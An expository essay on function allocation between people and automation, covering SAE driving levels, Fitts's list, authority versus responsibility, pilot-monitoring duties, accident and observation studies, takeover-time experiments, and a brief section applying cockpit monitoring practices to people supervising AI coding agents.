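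The better reason for giving this system no SAE level is that the driver cannot choose to use it. Tellis and colleagues apply the levels to functions that a driver can engage, but this system would start only after she had become unable to drive. Until then, she would have to do everything any other driver does. If the manufacturer instead let her switch it on and sleep, and it could reach a minimal risk condition whenever necessary, the same software would provide a Level 4 feature.

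## Dividing work by ability or by responsibility

Emergency braking may react faster than a driver can, but the driver is still responsible for all of the braking. An engineer who gave every job to whoever does it best would find this strange. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call dividing jobs between people and machines "function allocation", and they have disagreed for decades about how far it should depend on ability. Most of their work on this question consists of argument and classification, and few studies are experiments. This work can show that a division of work makes no sense, but not how often people fail at their part.

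### The 1951 list

The debate goes back to a report on air traffic control. Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, compared what people and machines could each do better. He edited the report for the US Air Navigation Development Board and wrote it with nine other psychologists. Their comparison had eleven entries:

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
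| --- | --- |
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
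| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Designers later turned this comparison into the rule that each function should go to whichever party performs it better. Its nickname is MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics* reports that most allocation methods still rely mainly on comparing capabilities, and treat cost, regulations and workers' health and safety as secondary.

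Fitts was more cautious than the rule. He compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers might build later. He also listed considerations that have little to do with who is better at a task, such as the cost of training and the skills that pilots lose when an autopilot does their flying. To divide work among people, he suggested giving decisions to the person with the best information. Pilots should make decisions about their own flight because they know how much fuel they have and whether ice is forming, while controllers should coordinate traffic over a wide area because they know about all of it.

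In his report, Fitts also considered automatic control with a person who watches and takes over in an emergency, a job that many drivers now have. He doubted that this would work well, because people with little to do become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. He added that a controller cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency without having followed the traffic beforehand. He suggested having machines monitor people instead, for example with equipment that stops a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The report's foreword predicts that some readers will disagree.

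A Level 2 driving feature requires the driver to supervise automation, which is much the same job that Fitts doubted people could do well. A designer who applied his whole chapter, not just the list, might have hesitated to build one. Fitts's doubt dates back to the list, and experiments have since measured how well people supervise automation.

### Critics and defenders of the list

In a 1963 paper in the Journal of Applied Psychology, Jordan accepted that the facts in such lists were correct but objected to comparing people with machines at all. To make the comparison, he argued, a designer has to describe the person's work in terms that also fit a machine. Once she has described it that precisely, an engineer can in principle build a machine to do it, and the person becomes unnecessary. Jordan thought that people and machines were complementary, since people are flexible but inconsistent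 and machines are the reverse. He therefore thought designers should look for a combination that works rather than decide which is better at each task.

The editor of the 1951 list came close to agreeing. In 1962 he called his attempt at a list trivial and somewhat misleading. He also argued that if engineers cannot build a machine that does something as well as a person, this shows only that psychologists do not yet understand how people do it.

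Jordan's point about inflexible machines holds up less well today than his point about comparison. Machine learning has given computers a form of inductive reasoning, which the 1951 list assigned to humans. Like the list, a design that relies on people being flexible and machines being rigid needs revising when machines improve.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, attacked a different assumption that the list encourages, namely that designers can move a function from a person to a machine and leave the rest of her work unchanged. They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They therefore consider "who does what" the wrong question and ask instead how to make people and automation "get along together".

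Evidence from cockpits fits this argument. Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a Georgia Institute of Technology report to NASA, describes research by Wiener and Curry, who found in 1980 that automation had reduced pilots' manual work but added mental work. In a later survey by Wiener, more than half of the pilots agreed that automation had not reduced their total workload. One reason was that they had to reprogram the flight computer, often during the approach, when they were already busy. The survey recorded pilots' opinions, not measured workload, but it suggests that the work had changed in kind as well as in amount. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) similarly argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator, who still has to deal with abnormal conditions.

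*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) calls for function allocation methods that cover ethics and cooperation as well as "who does what", and stresses the trade-offs between different ways of sharing the work.

The list also has defenders, who treat it as a scientific theory that explains which functions engineers automate, not as instructions for designers. On this view, the theory fits what engineers do, because they tend to automate fast, routine and precise work and leave planning and diagnosis to people. It is also simple and applies to many kinds of machine. The defenders admit that some of the eleven entries are out of date, but point out that the 1951 report had already warned about lost skills and poor monitoring. They also complain that theories of cooperation give no definite answer about whether to automate a particular function.

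This last complaint is a good one. If a ladder falls from a truck, either the driver or the car has to brake, however well they work together. Dekker and Woods are right that automation changes the driver's work, and her new job should be designed carefully, but somebody must still say what that job is. The rest of the defence answers the critics less well. Even if engineers usually automate what machines do better, it does not follow that they should, and a driver cannot tell from this tendency what she has to do in her own car.

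### Who decides and who acts

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank published a scale with ten levels of automation, which differ mainly in who chooses an action, who carries it out and what the computer tells the person. The table shortens Johnson's version of the scale and adds a lane change as an example. Its level numbers do not correspond to SAE's.

| Level | Who decides and who acts | Example: changing lanes |
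| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The person does the whole job until she hands it over for the computer to implement | The driver picks a gap and presses a button, and the car steers into it |
| 2 | The computer helps by determining the options | The car shows her the available gaps |
| 3 | The computer also suggests an option | The car recommends one gap, which she may ignore |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it | The car selects a gap, and she decides whether to steer into it |
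| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | The car moves over once she agrees |
| 6 | The computer informs the person in time for her to stop it | The car announces the move and makes it unless she cancels |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports it | The car changes lanes and then tells her |
| 8 | The computer reports only if the person asks | The car changes lanes and tells her if she asks |
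| 9 | The computer decides whether to report | The car changes lanes and tells her only if it calculates that she should know |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job | The car determines whether to change lanes at all, and whether to tell her |

Levels 5 and 6 show how this differs from a list of abilities. The car needs the same sensors and steering for both, and it may select the same gap. The levels differ only in what happens when the driver does nothing. If she is daydreaming, the car stays in its lane at Level 5 and changes lanes at Level 6.

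Johnson nevertheless groups these levels with the Fitts list, as categories of machine capability from which a designer can choose. This is partly fair, since a computer that does the whole job must be able to do it. But it doesn't account for pairs such as Levels 5 and 6, which require much the same ability but differ in authority.

The scale does not reliably show how much influence the person has in practice. An operator might keep overriding a highly automated system, while a company procedure might require someone to obey a simple warning device. The scale also does not settle who is responsible for the result. If the driver approves a lane change at Level 5 and the car hits a motorcycle, the level does not show whether she had promised to check the gap herself or had only agreed that changing lanes was a good idea.

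### Ability, authority, responsibility and control

Filling these gaps requires four separate terms:

- **Ability** is having the means to do something, including the time and information. A driver who cannot see the next lane lacks the ability to judge a gap there.
- **Authority** is permission to do it. A car may be able to change lanes by itself but have to wait for her approval.
- **Control** is actually influencing what happens. The car has control of the steering while it moves across, even if the driver could override it.
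- **Responsibility** is a duty assigned in advance, for which someone may have to answer afterwards. The driver might have the duty to check for motorcycles.

Ability and responsibility usually go together when one person drives an ordinary car, but they can also be divided differently. A horse is stronger than its rider and may react to danger sooner, but the rider normally has more authority and is responsible for most of what happens. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues extend this kind of analysis to autonomy, accountability and AI-based systems in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*.

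A second kind of authority is permission to change the division of work. A car might have the authority to steer but not to hand the steering back without the driver's agreement. A handover can leave nobody in control if the car registers that the driver has taken over while the driver assumes the car is still steering. One remedy is for the car to keep steering until it detects the driver's hands on the wheel.

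In a sensible division of work, nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. The designer should not let a car change lanes if it cannot find a safe gap, and should not hold a driver responsible for a lane change that she has no power to stop. The reverse does not follow, since a car that can change lanes safely does not automatically get permission to, and a driver may have permission to override the car without a duty to watch it.

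Johnson uses "authority" to mean having the resources to perform a function, and "responsibility" to mean being accountable for its outcome. Mismatches arise when the automation has the authority and a person keeps the responsibility. That person then has to monitor the automation, which is work that exists only because of how the designer divided the job. If they also lack the information or the controls to correct the automation, they are in what Woods called a "responsibility-authority double-bind".

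One of Johnson's examples is an American Airlines Boeing 757 that crashed into mountains near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots' chart and the flight computer used the same letter for different waypoints. The pilots selected the wrong one, and the aircraft followed the computer's path toward the mountains. The computer managed the flight path, but the pilots were still responsible for keeping the aircraft safe. Johnson suggests that they neglected this duty because they were busy or trusted the automation too much, and argues that the division of work did not make the duty clear. Because accidents can have many causes, this example illustrates a mismatch between the computer's task and the pilots' responsibility but does not prove that the mismatch was decisive.

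Researchers can also look for mismatches before anything goes wrong. Johnson's team built a simulation of an airliner's descent with four divisions of work. In the most manual one, the pilot enters every target heading, altitude and speed. The simulation separately counts the monitoring the pilot must do because of a mismatch. This kind of model can show where a design creates extra work, but not whether real pilots would do it, because simulated pilots only do what they are programmed to do.

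Removing a mismatch may create other problems. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014), which also uses a simulated descent, recommends examining several measures together because improving one may worsen another. For instance, if a designer gives the steering back to the pilot, the pilot has less automation to monitor but more flying to do.

In these terms, Level 2 driving has a mismatch by design, because the system has control but the driver is responsible for catching its mistakes. She has the authority to override it, so this is not necessarily a double-bind, but it becomes one if she cannot see a mistake in time to correct it. Level 3 narrows the mismatch, because the system has both control and the duty to detect and respond.

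### One lane change before and after an upgrade

Suppose a car has a Level 2 feature that can change lanes on a highway. Its sensors cover 200 feet behind the car, and the driver can see farther in her mirrors. The manufacturer then upgrades the sensors to cover 600 feet, even in darkness and rain, and the car becomes better than nearly any driver at judging gaps. The approaches treat the upgrade differently:

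| Approach | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of abilities | The car steers and the driver judges the gap | The car judges the gap too |
| Complementary abilities (Jordan) | The car steers steadily, and the driver handles unusual events, such as a police officer waving traffic across | She still handles unusual events, if the car remains inflexible |
| Changed work (Dekker and Woods) | The designer makes sure that she can see which gap the car has chosen and can stop the move | The designer reconsiders her job, because she will get less practice at judging gaps |
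| Sheridan and Verplank's levels | Level 5: the car moves once she approves | Still Level 5, unless the designer changes who decides |
| Division by role | The driver must check the gap and supervise the move | She must still do both until the manufacturer reassigns the work |

Someone following the list of abilities would move the gap-checking to the car as soon as the upgrade made the car better at it. If the upgrade were a software update, the driver's duties could change overnight. She might keep checking gaps unnecessarily, which is harmless, or she might hear that the car now checks them and assume it also watches for debris. The user of an AI agent would have the same problem if its developer switched to a better model and, without telling her, stopped expecting her to check some of its work.

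A series of such upgrades could also leave her with an odd collection of tasks. Johnson warns that when designers allocate functions by what automation can do, people get the leftover functions, which may be scattered and may not add up to a clear role. After a few more upgrades, the driver might be responsible only for dealing with police officers, fallen ladders and faded lane lines. Each transfer would have been reasonable by itself, but she would still have to watch the road constantly to do these few tasks.

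When work is divided by role, the driver's job stays the same until the manufacturer decides to change it and tells her. A higher level would still require J3016's minimum capabilities, and better sensors at the back of the car may supply only one of them. This stability is the main advantage of the approach, but it also means that the driver must keep checking gaps in traffic that the car judges better than she does, and she may veto good moves or approve them without looking.

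### When each approach is the better guide

Ability is the better guide when engineers decide what to build. It would make no sense to develop a car that steers itself if it steered worse than people do, or to ask drivers to judge the distance to other vehicles by eye when a radar could measure it. Ability also matters when a manufacturer proposes a new role for the system. *Requirements for effective function allocation* holds that each member of a team of people and machines must be capable of every function it receives, and of all of them together, including coordinating with the other members.

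Once the car is on the road, roles are usually a better guide than abilities to who should do what. The driver needs to know whether watching the next lane is her job before she knows how well the car will handle it. If she and the car were equally good at watching, comparing their abilities wouldn't settle who should do it. Two equally able pilots likewise have to agree on who is flying. If each assumes the other is doing it, an important job goes undone even though either could have done it. *Models for responsibility assignment* calls such a weakness a "responsibility vulnerability", and one type is a critical task that nobody has been assigned.

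Comparing abilities narrows the set of divisions of work that could succeed, and assigning roles picks one of them and makes it known. The two approaches conflict mainly when someone treats an improvement in ability as if it had already changed the roles, or keeps a person in a role they can no longer perform.

### Responsibility without ability

Suppose the lane-changing car starts to move over while a motorcycle is 200 feet back in the next lane, closing at 45 miles per hour. The motorcycle will arrive in about three seconds, and the car has not detected it. Under the manual, the driver must check every gap and correct any mistake. She had time to look if the car announced the move well in advance, but if it moved without notice, she has about three seconds to see the motorcycle, realize that the car has not responded to it, and steer back.

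Reaction times suggest how tight the timing is when a driver has to correct the car. Fitts cites an experiment in which pilots wore blindfolds while the aircraft's movements disoriented them, then had to level the plane once they could see their instruments. They took an average of 1.55 seconds just to begin moving the controls. A driver watching the road is less disoriented, but she also has to work out whether the car has made a mistake.

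It would be unfair to blame her for failing to do what hardly anyone could have done. The manufacturer chose the timing of the move and wrote the manual, so it created her inability as well as her duty. A sleeping Level 3 user is different, because she was able to respond when she turned the feature on and gave up that ability by going to sleep. She seems to have failed in her duty, at least if it was reasonable to expect her to stay awake.

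That last condition is harder to meet than it looks. If most people became drowsy after an hour with nothing to do, a user who fell asleep would be more like someone who had promised too much than someone who had broken a promise. A single lapse does not show that the role was unfair, but if attentive, well-informed people regularly lapse in the same situation, the fault probably lies with whoever designed the role.

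J3016 partly accounts for this by not requiring a Level 3 user to notice missing mirror glass. By the same reasoning, she should not be responsible for avoiding a motorcycle when she has no time to do so. A role may be unfair to give her even if it remains hers when she neglects it.

There may still be reasons to make someone pay for damage she could not have prevented. A law could hold a car's owner liable so that an injured motorcyclist gets compensation, without implying that the owner did anything wrong. But an owner told to pay for a crash needs only money or insurance, while a driver told to prevent one needs to see the motorcycle and have time to steer.

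## Pilot flying and pilot monitoring

Airline pilots divide their work by role on every flight, although either can fly the aircraft. At any moment, one is the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path. The other is the pilot monitoring, who watches the path, the aircraft's systems and the pilot flying, speaks up when something is wrong, and steps in if necessary. Accident reviews and cockpit observations show fairly well what monitoring pilots miss, but less well how many accidents they prevent.

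### How two pilots divide a flight

The main US guidance is *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), a voluntary circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA wants each airline's procedures to name exactly one pilot flying and one pilot monitoring at every point in a flight. The pilot flying keeps that role while the autopilot is on, just as a driver using cruise control is still the driver. If she needs to do something distracting, such as working out a route to another airport, she should first hand control to the other pilot.

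The pilots transfer the flying role aloud. One assigns the role, the other accepts it, and they briefly review what the aircraft is doing, so that neither wrongly assumes the other is flying.

Captains and first officers usually take turns flying, often on alternate flights, according to the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). They can also exchange roles during a flight. When a first officer takes control, her skill doesn't change, but she becomes responsible for the aircraft's path. The captain makes the final decisions in either role, so command is separate from both flying and monitoring.

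Ability still has some influence on who flies. Some airlines require the captain to take off and land in poor weather, presumably because captains have more experience. Equipment matters too, since on most airliners only the captain can reach the tiller that steers the aircraft on the ground. These factors affect who gets the role, but its duties are the same whoever has it.

Pilots can also lose track of who is doing what. In 1990, a DC-9 taxied onto an active runway in Detroit without clearance, and a Boeing 727 hit it while taking off. The NTSB found that "a virtual reversal of roles" between the DC-9's pilots had contributed to their failure to stop, along with poor signs, markings and lighting at the airport.

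### From "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring"

The monitoring pilot used to be called the "pilot not flying", which described her only by what she was not doing. The FAA wrote in an earlier edition of the circular, *AC 120-71A* (2003), that this title "misses the point", because research, accident data and pilots' own experience showed how important her monitoring was.

The duty to monitor is older than the title "pilot monitoring." In 1994, the NTSB described the non-flying pilot's work as helping with instruments and controls, performing checklists and callouts, and challenging the flying pilot's errors before they became dangerous. The main change since then was that procedures spelled out the monitoring more fully. Dismukes and Berman's *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010) reports that many airlines adopted the new title after 2003 and wrote at least some monitoring duties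 into their manuals. By 2017, the FAA wanted the pilot monitoring to follow the aircraft's current and projected path at all times, and wanted airlines to specify which deviations she must call out and when she should take over.

Badly designed procedures can interfere with monitoring even when a pilot has been assigned that role. The FAA describes an airline that required an announcement to passengers whenever the aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet. Pilots were also likely to receive new altitude clearances and radio frequency changes at that point, so the announcement distracted one pilot when both needed to follow the flight. The airline dropped the requirement. The FAA also reported in 2017 that airline manuals still did not always define the two roles clearly.

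### One altitude deviation

Suppose a controller has cleared an airliner to descend to 6,000 feet. The captain is flying by hand and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. He is looking for another aircraft and forgets to level off. Suppose also that the airline's procedures require the pilot monitoring to call out every 100 feet of deviation, and to take over if the pilot flying neither answers nor corrects after two callouts.

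| Altitude | First officer | Captain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7,000 feet | Calls "one thousand to go" | Acknowledges, then looks outside again |
| 5,900 feet | Sees that the aircraft has not leveled off and calls "one hundred low" | Does not respond |
| 5,800 feet | Calls "two hundred low, climb" | Does not respond |
| 5,700 feet | Says "I have control" and begins to level off | Says "you have control" and becomes the pilot monitoring |

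The first officer has taken control 12 seconds after the aircraft passed 6,000 feet. If the captain had answered "correcting" and leveled off after the first callout, she would have kept monitoring. She tells him about the problem before she touches the controls because he can usually fix it fastest, and because two people flying at once is a new danger. But his silence might mean he is ill. The FAA suggests that airlines consider a takeover after two unanswered challenges, or when a pilot shows signs of subtle incapacitation.

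Fixed limits also make it easier for the first officer to speak up. She doesn't have to decide whether a 100-foot deviation is worth mentioning to her captain, because the airline has already decided. After she takes over, the captain is still in command and can take the aircraft back, but he has to say so.

### Unchallenged errors in accidents

The NTSB looked at cases in which this sequence broke down. US airlines had 293 accidents from 1978 through 1990, and the board conducted major investigations of 75. It selected the 37 in which it had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor (one was technically an incident). It identified 302 errors in the investigation records, of which 70 were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and 53 of the 70 involved an uncorrected error that the board had identified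 as a cause.

Crews were worst at challenging poor decisions. Tactical decisions, such as continuing an approach that the pilots should have abandoned, made up 22 percent of the original errors but 40 percent of the unchallenged ones. Most of these unchallenged decisions were failures to act. The NTSB suggests that such errors are hard to challenge because nothing signals when to speak, so a first officer may wait, hoping the captain will act soon. She may also worry that he will see speaking up as a challenge to his authority.

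The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents, although captains fly only about half of all flights. The NTSB then set aside 22 accidents in which bad weather, taxiing or a captain's takeover might explain why the captain was flying. The captain was flying in 13 of the other 15. This fits the idea that captains' errors are harder to challenge, but captains may also decide more slowly when they are busy flying, as an earlier simulator experiment suggested. The NTSB drew no conclusion from the pattern.

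The records could not show whether a silent pilot had missed the error or had noticed it and said nothing. The two problems need different remedies, since better displays won't help a pilot who is afraid to speak. The sample also leaves out every flight on which a challenge prevented an accident, so it cannot show how often monitoring works.

### Monitoring on ordinary flights

Dismukes and Berman studied flights that ended normally. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines between 2005 and 2008 and noted every deviation from procedure he could see, however small. He recorded 899, or about 15 per flight.

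| Kind of deviation | Number | Share caught and corrected | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flying, navigation and other primary procedures | 314 | 35% | The captain programs a speed above the legal limit |
| Checklists | 194 | 14% | A pilot says that an item is set without looking at it |
| Monitoring | 391 | 6% | The pilot monitoring does not call "one thousand feet to go" |

The crews corrected only 18 percent of the deviations, sometimes with help from air traffic controllers or others. The other pilot caught 63 percent of the corrected deviations, or about one in nine of all deviations. Lapses in monitoring were the least likely to be noticed, probably because they leave little trace. If the pilot monitoring forgets an altitude call and the autopilot levels off correctly, nothing reveals that she forgot.

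These figures make crews look worse than they were. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots deviated on well under 1 percent of the opportunities to do so. In a sample of 31 flights, 89 percent of deviations had no visible effect beyond slightly weakening a safeguard. Other researchers, who probably left out many minor deviations, found higher rates of correction: 36 percent in an audit of airline flights and 63 percent in a simulator. Berman was also the only observer, so nobody could check his judgments, and the pilots knew he was there.

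The most serious lapses occurred on approaches. Eleven approaches were unstabilized, meaning that the aircraft's speed, path or configuration was outside the airline's limits. Eight were still unstabilized at the final checkpoint, where procedures required the crew to abandon the landing, but the crews landed anyway. None of the monitoring pilots on the 11 approaches said what was wrong and by how much, for example "we're twenty knots fast". The airlines did not require such specific calls, and Dismukes and Berman recommend requiring them.

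Rank seems to have affected how well pilots monitored, even though captains and first officers had the same duty in that role. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9 percent of the flying pilot's deviations, but first officers caught only 12.1 percent. First officers did not make significantly more deviations of their own while monitoring, so they were probably not simply worse at following procedures. They may have noticed fewer deviations because they had less experience, or they may have noticed them and not spoken up. Like the NTSB, Dismukes and Berman could not tell which.

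Failures to monitor or challenge occurred in 84 percent of the accidents reviewed, but pilots on the ordinary flights observed also left most deviations uncorrected. Finding a monitoring failure after a crash therefore does not show that the crew was monitoring unusually badly. The comparison is rough, because the errors missed by the accident crews were much more serious.

Like Fitts, the FAA links some lapses to boredom. It adds that people find it hard to watch continuously for rare errors. Pilots are often unaware that their monitoring has become worse. Experiments on drivers can test some of these explanations more directly than cockpit observation can.

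### Flying with one pilot

Proposals to remove one pilot from the cockpit raise the question of what the second pilot contributes. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has studied "extended minimum crew operations" (eMCOs), in which two pilots handle takeoff and landing but only one flies during cruise. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the risks of these operations for the agency in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*. EASA concluded that safety equivalent to that of two-pilot flights "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits.

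This conclusion is based on missing proof, not a measured rise in accidents, and it does not isolate the value of monitoring. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the absence of cross-checking as a risk, along with fatigue, drowsiness and incapacitation of the only pilot. A second pilot supervises the first and can take over if the first cannot continue, and a single-pilot cockpit loses both safeguards. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, argues that automation cannot compensate for this loss. Its members' jobs are at stake, but its list of risks largely matches AFM's.

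In September 2026, the FAA announced that it would stop letting single pilots fly certain Cessna Citation jets designed for two. According to The National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026), the regulator estimated that these jets had about twice the accident rate of other Cessna jets when both were flown by one pilot. Because both groups had a single pilot, this comparison also does not show what accidents a second pilot would have prevented.

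### What carries over to supervising an AI agent

Dismukes and Berman suggested in 2010 that artificial intelligence might one day provide agents that help pilots catch deviations. The machine would then be the monitor, as Fitts had proposed for air traffic control. When a person supervises an AI agent, these roles are reversed. In some ways, the supervisor is less like the pilot monitoring than like a pilot flying alone on autopilot, because no second person is checking whether she is still paying attention.

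Defined callouts would transfer well. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a store's payment page. Before the agent starts, its mode could define the deviations that matter, such as editing files outside the payment folder or deleting customer records. An alert should name the deviation, because "editing the customer database" is more informative than "unusual activity". Under the cockpit's two-challenge rule, a first officer gives her captain a chance to correct his error. That rule makes less sense here because a user can stop the agent at the first sign of trouble.

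Explicit handover would also help. If the agent needs the user to log in to a page, it should state what it has finished and what is left, and she should confirm that she is taking over. Otherwise she may assume that it is still working while it waits for her, or both may change the same file.

The cockpit is a poor guide where it relies on the two pilots having similar skills. A first officer can recognize a bad descent because she flies descents herself, but users may ask an agent for code they could not write. They could test whether a payment goes through, yet miss a security flaw that a programmer would see. Pilots also have flight instruments, while users may have only the agent's summary of its own work. If the summary leaves out a mistake, they will not find it by reading more carefully. The FAA tells pilots to consider that their displays may be wrong and to look for other evidence.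 That is good advice for users too, provided the product lets them see the files themselves.

Speed is the other difference. The first officer had 12 seconds to notice the descent, speak twice and take over, but an agent can delete a folder before its user has read the command. Unlike an aircraft in flight, however, an agent can stop and wait, so a designer can make it ask for the user's approval before every deletion. The user then has as long as she needs to check the command, though she may still lack the skill to judge it.

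## Experiments on supervising and on standing ready

A driver using a Level 2 feature has to watch the road, much as a monitoring pilot watches the flight. The user of a Level 3 feature can look away until she hears an alert. Researchers have tested both jobs in driving simulators and on closed tracks, where they can stage the same emergency for dozens of people and time their reactions. These experiments show how people respond to a particular emergency, but not how often such emergencies happen on the road or how people behave after months of using a feature.

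### Supervision and receptivity

SAE International distinguishes supervising from standing ready by whether the person has to look for problems or can wait for a signal. A driver supervising a Level 1 or 2 feature monitors it, responds when it does something inappropriate, and completes the rest of the driving task. If adaptive cruise control lets the gap to the car ahead shrink in a curve, the driver has to notice this herself and brake, because she may get no alert.

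A Level 3 user needs receptivity instead, the ability to reliably turn her attention to a signal when it comes. SAE International compares it to noticing a fire alarm or a ringing telephone, which people can do without listening for either.

A supervising driver can look away from the road briefly but has to keep looking back without a prompt. SAE International accepts that drivers of ordinary cars can still monitor well enough to drive when they look away briefly to tune the radio or read a sign.

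A Level 3 user also has to respond to some events that trigger no alert. In one of SAE International's examples, the left front tire bursts while a Level 3 feature is driving in stop-and-go traffic. The user feels the car pull hard to the left, takes over and steers onto the shoulder. She does not have to notice missing mirror glass, because her duty covers only what she could reasonably hear or feel while reading.

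| Event | Driver using a Level 2 feature | Fallback-ready user of a Level 3 feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car follows too closely in a curve | Must notice and brake | Need not notice |
| The system issues an alert | Must respond, but must not wait for alerts | Must respond promptly |
| A tire bursts | Must respond | Must respond, even without an alert |
| The glass falls out of a side mirror | May notice when she checks the mirror | Need not notice |

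SAE International expects drivers at Levels 0 to 2, like Level 3 users, to be receptive to evident failures, such as a broken tie rod in the steering. A supervising driver therefore has to monitor the driving and stay receptive, while a Level 3 user only has to stay receptive.

The fire alarm is a good comparison for noticing a request to intervene, but not for responding to one. People who hear a fire alarm can usually leave the building without knowing much about the fire. A Level 3 user has to start driving a moving car in traffic that she may not have looked at for half an hour.

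### Drivers who saw the object and hit it

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people do not excel at staying vigilant, even for short periods, when they supervise automation. Some drivers pick up a phone, while others intend to pay attention but their minds wander because the drive is monotonous. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) notes earlier findings that drivers may look away from the road more when a partially automated system is on. A camera can detect a driver looking at her phone, but it has more trouble detecting a wandering mind, because her eyes may still be on the road.

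Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) at Volvo Cars tested whether keeping eyes on the road is enough to supervise automation. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* reports their three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The main result comes from 76 of these drivers, whom Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later analyzed in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

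Each participant supervised a car that followed another vehicle at up to 70 kilometers (43 miles) per hour. In this Wizard-of-Oz experiment, the car appeared to be automated but was secretly controlled by a safety driver in the back seat. The car drove reliably for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front suddenly left the lane and revealed either a garbage bag or a stationary balloon car about 200 feet ahead. The participant had about three seconds to steer or brake. The test car did neither and gave no warning.

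Sixty of the participants had detailed classroom training, and the other 16 read instructions. The researchers told them all to supervise continuously and gave objects in the lane as an example of when they would have to intervene. Participants who looked away repeatedly or for too long got reminders to watch the road. Victor and colleagues report that the reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it.

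Pipkorn and colleagues used video to time each driver's reactions. Drivers who crashed were generally later at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never put their hands on the wheel. Thirty participants had to keep their hands on the wheel throughout, but they responded no differently from the rest. The drivers who crashed had seen the object, but about 95 percent of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with it. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch.

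This explanation calls for some caution. Participants rated their trust in the car only after the event, and someone who has just hit a garbage bag has a reason to say that she trusted the car to avoid it. The late reactions on video are better evidence because they do not depend on the drivers' own accounts. Also, Pipkorn and colleagues report that 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had looked relatively little at the road ahead in the half hour before the event. The drivers were looking at the object when it mattered, but many may have had a poorer grasp of the situation by then.

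The researchers hid the object behind another vehicle and left drivers little time to react, so the 28 percent is also not an estimate of how often supervising drivers crash. Even under these conditions, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the object. All 76 were using automation, so the figure does not show how many would have hit the object if they had been driving themselves.

It does show that telling people their role may not be enough to make them perform it. Some of these drivers seem to have learned more from watching the car drive well for half an hour than from their clear instructions.

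### How long people take to take over

At Level 3, the first thing to measure is how long a person takes to respond to an alert. SAE International doesn't specify exactly how much warning the person must get, although a law or regulation may.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-urgent takeovers. Earlier research had concentrated on emergencies, and Eriksson and Stanton found few studies of more common cases, such as a planned exit from a highway. Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that they observed 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 miles per hour, with and without a second task. The participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 195 feet in the shorter time and half a mile in the longer.

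Participants who were busy with another task responded more slowly, and their times varied more. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) recommends that designers consider this whole range, not just the average. This is good advice, because slower users most need protection from a short warning. The slowest takeover took 25.7 seconds, but this does not prove that the participant needed that long. Nothing dangerous was about to happen, so that person may have been in no hurry.

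How much warning a system can give depends on why the driver has to take over. *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* describes a simulator experiment set up to resemble Level 3. When the automated section of road was about to end, drivers got mild signals and had 45 seconds to take over. After an unexpected event, such as the loss of sensors, they got a stronger alarm and had 8 seconds. Every takeover that Eriksson and Stanton recorded took less than 45 seconds, but the slowest took much longer than 8.

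People do hurry when they have to. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or higher. Zhang and colleagues found that average takeover times were shorter when:

- the situation was more urgent
- the driver was not holding a device
- the driver was not doing another task that required looking at something
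- the driver had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment
- the request used sound or vibration, and not just a visual signal or no signal at all.

They found no consistent effect of age.

This is a problem for Level 3, because its main attraction is that the user can do something else. Her role allows her to read on a phone, but that kind of activity slows her down when she has to take over. Zhang and colleagues also found that the average and the spread of takeover times rose together, so a condition that adds a second to the average could add much more for the slowest people.

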